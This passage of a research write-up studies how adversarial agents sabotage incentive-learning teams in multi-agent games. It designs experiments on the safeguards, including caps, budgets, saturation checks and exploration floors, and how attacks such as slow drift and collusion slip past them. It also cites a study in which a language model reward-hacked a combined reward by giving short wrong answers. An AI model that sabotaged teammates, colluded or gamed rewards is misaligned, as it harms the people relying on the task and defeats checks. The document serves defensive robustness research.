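In the original tests, Reciprocators were hard to exploit. Two plain policy-gradient learners playing each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma averaged -1.98 each, close to mutual defection. When such a learner faced a Reciprocator, it averaged -1.06 and the Reciprocator -1.03. Even a method that had practised against thousands of training runs gained only a small advantage, averaging -0.98 to the Reciprocator's -1.06.

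The adaptive attack did far more damage. The table includes Stag Hunt, a game in which each player earns 5 if all hunt a stag together, but any player can earn 1 by hunting a hare alone.

| Game | Reciprocators' success rate | Under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| ER(4,2) | 80–90% | Below 30% |
| ER(4,3) | 80–90% | Near zero |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 2–4 players | About 90% | Below 10% |
| Stag Hunt, 2–4 players | 80–90% | Near zero |

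These results are compatible with the original ones because Zhou and colleagues tested opponents whose objective was a high return for themselves, whereas an attacker whose objective is to make the team fail may accept a low return. The original results on exploitation are therefore weak evidence of resistance to sabotage.

However, the results provide little evidence about caps on rewards from other agents, because Reciprocators don't give one another rewards. The effect also depends on the learner, since the same attack barely affected LIO agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

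### Games that cannot test a cap

In most of these games, the attacker can make the team fail just by refusing to do its part. Nikkhoo and colleagues showed this with an adversary that never moved. The success rate was zero in ER(2,1) and ER(4,3), but in ER(4,2) the other three robots still reached the best joint reward. An adversary that tried to minimise its own reward produced the same pattern.

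With $A$ adversaries in ER(N,M), the honest robots can fill the lever and the door by themselves only if

$$N - A \ge M + 1$$

When a game fails this condition, the adversary can stop the team whatever limits the recipients put on incentives:

| Game with one adversary | Agents needed | Honest agents | Can it test a cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER(2,1) | 2 | 1 | No |
| ER(4,3) | 4 | 3 | No |
| ER(4,2) | 3 | 3 | Yes |
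| Two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, scored by mutual cooperation | 2 | 1 | No |
| Stag Hunt with N players | N | N - 1 | No |

Li and colleagues added Stag Hunt as a more demanding benchmark for the learners. It is also easier to attack, because one player hunting hares is enough to prevent every stag capture.

The ER(4,2) result is informative because three honest Reciprocators could have escaped without the attacker, yet success fell below 30%. The attacker must therefore have disrupted what they learned or did. To find out how, an experimenter should repeat an adaptive attack with the attacker's incentive rewards switched off, and again with the attacker standing still and only sending rewards. These tests are needed because a cap on incentive rewards can prevent only the damage that depends on them.

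### An experiment in the Escape Room

A suitable game is ER(5,2) with two robots that never leave the start. The other three are honest LIO agents, just enough for two to pull the lever and one to go through the door. When the idle robots give no rewards, this is essentially ER(3,2), where Yang and colleagues' agents came close to a joint return of 8. A return well below 8 in that case would point to a fault in the setup.

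Each condition changes only what the idle robots send to the honest ones:

| Condition | Payments from the idle robots |
|---|---|
| No attack | None |
| Oversized constant | One sends 50 at every step |
| Constant at the cap | One sends 2 at every step |
| Wrong action | One sends 2 for standing still on the fifth and last step |
| Slow drift | One starts by sending 2 for pulling the lever, then gradually moves the whole payment to standing still over 10,000 episodes |
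| Collusion | Both send 1 for standing still on the last step |

The wrong-action payment comes last because a sender that spends its budget on the first step merely delays the escape. In the collusion condition, neither sender reaches the cap.

The experimenter would run every condition with no safeguards, with each of four safeguards alone, and with all four together. The safeguards are a cap of 2, an episode budget of 2, a saturation check and an exploration floor. LIO normally has an exploration floor, so random exploration must fade to zero in the runs meant to lack one.

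Each combination also needs learners with and without a baseline, which makes 72 combinations in all. If the baseline lets an otherwise unprotected team succeed despite the constant payment of 50, the main problem was probably noise or early commitment. If both kinds of learner prolong the episode to its time limit, the payment is probably rewarding delay. Running every episode for exactly five steps, even after an escape, would remove that reward and confirm the explanation.

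### What each safeguard should do

These predictions follow from the earlier calculations and apply to each safeguard on its own:

| Safeguard | Should prevent | Should not prevent | Evidence against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | Any extra harm from paying 50 instead of 2 | Waiting to collect the payment at every step | Teams escape promptly under either constant |
| Episode budget | Waiting for a constant payment | A payment for standing still on the last step | Teams still wait under the constant payments |
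| Saturation check | Lasting harm from a constant payment, if the recipient has tried different actions | Payments for the wrong action | Teams fail to recover after ignoring the sender |
| Exploration floor | Permanent commitment to one action | Failure while a payment makes standing still more rewarding | Teams recover no faster after the attack than teams without a floor |

The cap also allows an exact check of the program. It turns incentive rewards of 50 and 2 into the same number, so a run with one should be identical to a run with the other if both start from the same random seed. If they differ, the unclipped reward is reaching the learner somewhere.

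In this game the budget makes the cap redundant, since a budget of 2 already limits any single incentive reward to 2. Measuring what the cap adds requires a task with several rewarded pulls, where the budget has to be larger than the cap.

Together, the four safeguards should protect the team from both constant payments, but not from the wrong-action payment or collusion. Only the robot at the door has a reason to pay for pulling, so a puller gains more by waiting for the last step, as in the earlier ER(3,1) example. If teams escaped anyway, that calculation would have left out something important.

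Slow drift is a harder case for the saturation check. Halfway through the change, the sender gives a reward of 1 for either action, so its rewards briefly look unconditional. The two rewards differ by less than 0.1 for only about 500 of the 10,000 episodes, so a check that averages over several thousand episodes would probably miss this period.

### What to measure

The main result should be the honest agents' task return, excluding incentive payments, because constant payments can raise a robot's total reward even while the team fails. The adversary's return should have its own column. In the Escape Room, the adaptive attacker's reward rose above its teammates', so a team total could hide their losses.

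Combined rewards can be misleading in language-model training. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct answers and for short ones. A model trained on the sum of the two rewards gave a very short wrong answer when asked for the remainder of a large power divided by 21. In one test, a model trained on the sum solved only 22% of problems within four attempts, compared with 58% when brevity was rewarded only in correct answers. Lowering the weight on brevity delayed the collapse in performance but did not prevent it.

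A cap might likewise only delay a failure, so training has to continue well past the point where a team that isn't under attack succeeds. The original constant-payment attack looked partly harmless for about 1,800 episodes. A reasonable schedule is to run the attack for 30,000 episodes, stop the payments, and train for another 30,000.

Three further measures show what the protection costs and how well the team recovers:

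- **Time to recover** is the number of episodes after the attack before task return is back to 90% of its clean level. Runs that never recover should be counted separately, since an average would hide them.
- **False alarms** are the occasions when a recipient ignores an honest sender. The count should include the period after the team has learned its task, when honest payments can look constant, and an extra clean run in which task rewards grow.
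- **Cooperation lost without an attack** is the drop in task return that the safeguards cause by themselves. The experimenter should measure it with random exploration both on and off, because robots that keep learning would keep the floor.

When Altmann and colleagues tested changing rewards, they counted cooperative acts, such as how often both players cooperated, instead of comparing reward totals whose scale kept changing. This approach would also be useful for testing the safeguards.

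The protection that does best against the fixed attacks should then be tested against an attacker trained to defeat it. Passing this test would still be only narrow evidence that it works. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that methods for learning incentives had so far worked only with relatively simple agents and environments. It also warns against relying on every agent using the same learning algorithm, so a later test should include agents with different learning algorithms in one team.

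### How many runs are enough

Two runs of the same program can end very differently because of random starting values and random actions. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\Delta$ is the difference to be detected, each setting needs about

$$n = 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

seeds for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. *What Broke & Why* (2026) works through a case with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes 16 seeds, and detecting one of 2 points takes 99.

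Results for Escape Room teams may vary much more, because a run can end in almost complete success or complete failure. If half the runs succeed, the standard deviation is about 50 points. Sixteen seeds are enough to detect a difference of 50 points, but detecting a difference of 20 points takes 99. The ten runs per setting in the *PIMbot* papers are probably enough to show a drop from 90% to 10%, but they are too few to show that a safeguard barely reduces performance when nobody attacks.

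A safeguard can also pass every test run and still have a high failure rate. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) calculates that zero successes in 50 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 7.1%. By the same formula, a safeguard that never fails in ten runs could still have a true failure rate of up to 28%. The paper also runs every method on the same 50 seeds and compares the results seed by seed, which can remove some of the noise.

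Very small samples can give false confidence. *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning, found that the 95% confidence interval was sometimes narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by repeatedly resampling the completed runs. But *Position* (2024) found that in its own comparisons these intervals were unreliable with fewer than 100 seeds.

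A practical plan is to run each of the 72 combinations with 20 seeds, for a total of 1,440 runs, and then run the few most important comparisons with 100 new seeds. The experimenter should choose those comparisons in advance, because comparing each protected team with the unprotected one would take 60 tests, and at the 5% level about three would look significant by chance even if no safeguard had any effect.

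Reports should show every run as well as the average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a popular summary statistic, the interquartile mean, that discards the best and worst quarters of the runs. This makes comparisons between algorithms steadier, but in a safety test it could discard all the failures.

### Checking a claim of robustness

These questions apply to any claim that a team can withstand hostile incentives:

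- Could the honest agents complete the task if the adversary did nothing?
- Did the attacker know the limits, and could it change its payments and actions in response?
- Did any attack reward the wrong action while staying within the cap and budget?
- Does the main result exclude incentives and the adversary's own reward?
- How much did the protected team lose when nobody attacked, and how often did it ignore an honest sender?
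- Did the researchers test each safeguard alone, with the others genuinely switched off?
- Did training continue long enough to reveal a delayed failure?
- How many seeds did they use, and what happened in the worst runs?
- Which attack succeeded? If none did, the attacks may have been too weak.
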